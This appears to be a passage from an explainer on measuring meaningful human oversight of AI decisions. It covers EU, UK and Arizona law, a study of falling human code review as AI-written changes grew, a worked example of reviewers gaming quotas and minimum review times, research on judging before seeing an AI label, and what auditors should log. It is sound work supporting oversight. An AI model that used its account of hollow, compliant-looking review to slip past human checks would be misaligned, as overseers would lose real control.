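Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are now due to apply from December 2027. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it. The article doesn't set how long they should take, how many decisions they should inspect or how often they should disagree. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such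 as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist, where at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act's record-keeping article requires these systems' logs to identify those people, but not to record how long each spent on the match.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, a company can't avoid this restriction just by having an employee sign off every decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement. Whether reviewers ever change a decision is therefore relevant, but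 the guidelines set no override rate or minimum review time.

The UK has since written the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, comes closest to naming one of the measures in its AI guidance, where it tells organisations to analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they have genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer of a very accurate classifier will also agree with it nearly all the time.

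Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, covers the kind of decision at issue in the Cigna case. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law in effect requires a verification rate of 100% for these denials. A doctor who signed 50 of them with one click would find it very hard to claim to have reviewed each one. But the law sets no minimum time and doesn't list what the doctor must read, so opening each denial for a second would produce a log that looked compliant.

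None of these texts treats review time as evidence of oversight. The EDPS checklist does include average reaction time, but it is only guidance for the EU's own institutions.

### A company that reviewed a smaller share of its code

Few records follow the same organisation's reviewers over several years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses one from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools within a year. The data cover 196,212 code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. The share of changes that at least one human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

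The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. These figures imply that people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before (3.1 × 68 / 89 ≈ 2.4), so the reviewers had not necessarily stopped caring.

The share of changes that a human reviewer commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers running out of time than a change in how much they trusted the code.

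Time and frequency also moved in different directions here. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments without needing more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues suggest that reviewers engaged more with them. But the interval includes hours or days when the reviewer was waiting for the author or working on something else, so it isn't a review response time.

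Code review is only partly comparable to overseeing a classifier. A code change has no single label that is right or wrong, and the developer who submits it has often looked at it already. Colleagues read each other's code partly to learn how it works, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line. The company also began to approve some changes automatically late in the period, so the fall in human review partly reflects a policy rather than reviewers' choices.

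The effect on quality is unclear. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden decline in quality. But He and colleagues note that reversals don't capture defects that stay in the code or changes that make it harder to maintain.

A few people can dominate a record like this, as three doctors apparently did at Cigna. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors probably caused it.

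### When the measure becomes a target

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had gamed the company's target, which counted completed changes. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers met the target with real work rather than by splitting it into smaller pieces. Human review, which had no target, became less frequent. The researchers recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well.

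This advice is reasonable, but such targets are easier to game than the number of completed changes. He and colleagues themselves cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target.

Suppose a moderator has 20 minutes to check 400 posts. With no target, they open 20 posts and study each for a minute. A manager then requires them to open at least 20% of the posts. They study 19 posts as before and open another 61 for about a second each. The manager notices the one-second reviews and sets a minimum of 12 seconds per review. The moderator now leaves 75 posts open for 12 seconds each without reading them, which leaves time to study only five.

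| | No target | 20% quota | Quota and 12 s minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts studied for a minute | 20 | 19 | 5 |
| Posts opened but not read | 0 | 61 | 75 |
| Verification rate | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean review response time | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Median review response time | 60 s | 1 s | 12 s |

The minimum time raises the median from 1 second to 12 and leaves the verification rate and the mean unchanged. A manager would probably think the minimum had worked, but the moderator now studies about a quarter as many posts as under the quota alone.

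An analyst who saw the individual review times would notice a cluster just above 12 seconds, starting on the day the rule took effect. They might also find that the moderator almost never overrides a label in those reviews. Both patterns would be hard to explain if the moderator were reading the posts.

Targets can also push reviewers to work faster. Cigna sent each medical director a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica doesn't report that the figures affected anyone's pay. Still, doctors who know that their employer counts cleared cases have a reason to spend less time on each one.

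### Deciding before seeing the label

A minimum review time makes reviewers wait after they have seen the classifier's decision. Some researchers have instead put the wait before the AI's answer, or asked people for their own judgement first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 participants to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier. An AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Some participants had to wait for the suggestion, some had to choose before they saw it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The main comparison combines the three designs, so it is weaker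 evidence that a wait works by itself.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer on the task, so a manager who monitored only review times couldn't have seen that the procedure had changed their decisions.

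Kunar's mammogram experiments and Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments also support having reviewers make their own judgement first. The benefit may grow over months of use. Spatola reports that people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more and later became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a way to measure whether reviewers share a classifier's blind spots, by dividing their miss rate on the classifier's own errors by their miss rate on errors that someone else seeded independently. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of posts, and a moderator who opens every post misses 20% of the seeded errors. If the moderator's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, 1% of all posts would end up with a wrong label (0.05 × 0.20). But if the moderator misses 50% of the classifier's own errors, the ratio is 2.5, and 2.5% of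 all posts end up with a wrong label (0.05 × 0.50).

A ratio above 1 can arise because seeing the label sways the moderator or because the same posts are hard for both the moderator and the classifier. To find out which, an organisation could hide the label until the moderator has given a first verdict. If the ratio falls towards 1, the label was probably swaying the moderator. If it stays at 2.5, the moderator probably needs more context or training, and changing the order of the screens won't help much.

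### What an auditor should request

An auditor who receives only a monthly average can't undo the averaging, so the request should be for one row per decision, including the decisions that nobody opened. For each one, the auditor needs:

- the label, the confidence score, and the version and cut-offs of the classifier that produced them;
- the times when the item appeared, when the reviewer opened it and each piece of evidence, and when they gave a verdict, with any periods of inactivity;
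- the verdict, along with any judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the label;
- whether the reviewer signed the decision as part of a batch, and whether the software forced them to open the item;
- a code that identifies the reviewer without naming them, and the length of their queue at the time.

The auditor should also ask for the dates of every quota, minimum time and scorecard, because a change in the figures on one of those dates may be due to the rule rather than a change in how reviewers work. Results from seeded errors, second reviews and appeals are the only part of the record that can show whether inspections caught anything. To interpret appeals, the auditor also needs the number of people who could have appealed, since a company that reverses 200 decisions out of 300,000 may have made few mistakes or may have few customers who complain.

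Sitting beside a few reviewers for an hour also helps show what the log records as an inspection and what it misses.

In the Cigna case, rows like these would show whether 50 denials share a single timestamp and whether anyone had opened a patient's file beforehand. For Lavender, the most useful column would list what each officer opened before approving a target. If an organisation never recorded when reviewers opened items, the auditor should report its verification rate as unknown, even if every decision is signed.
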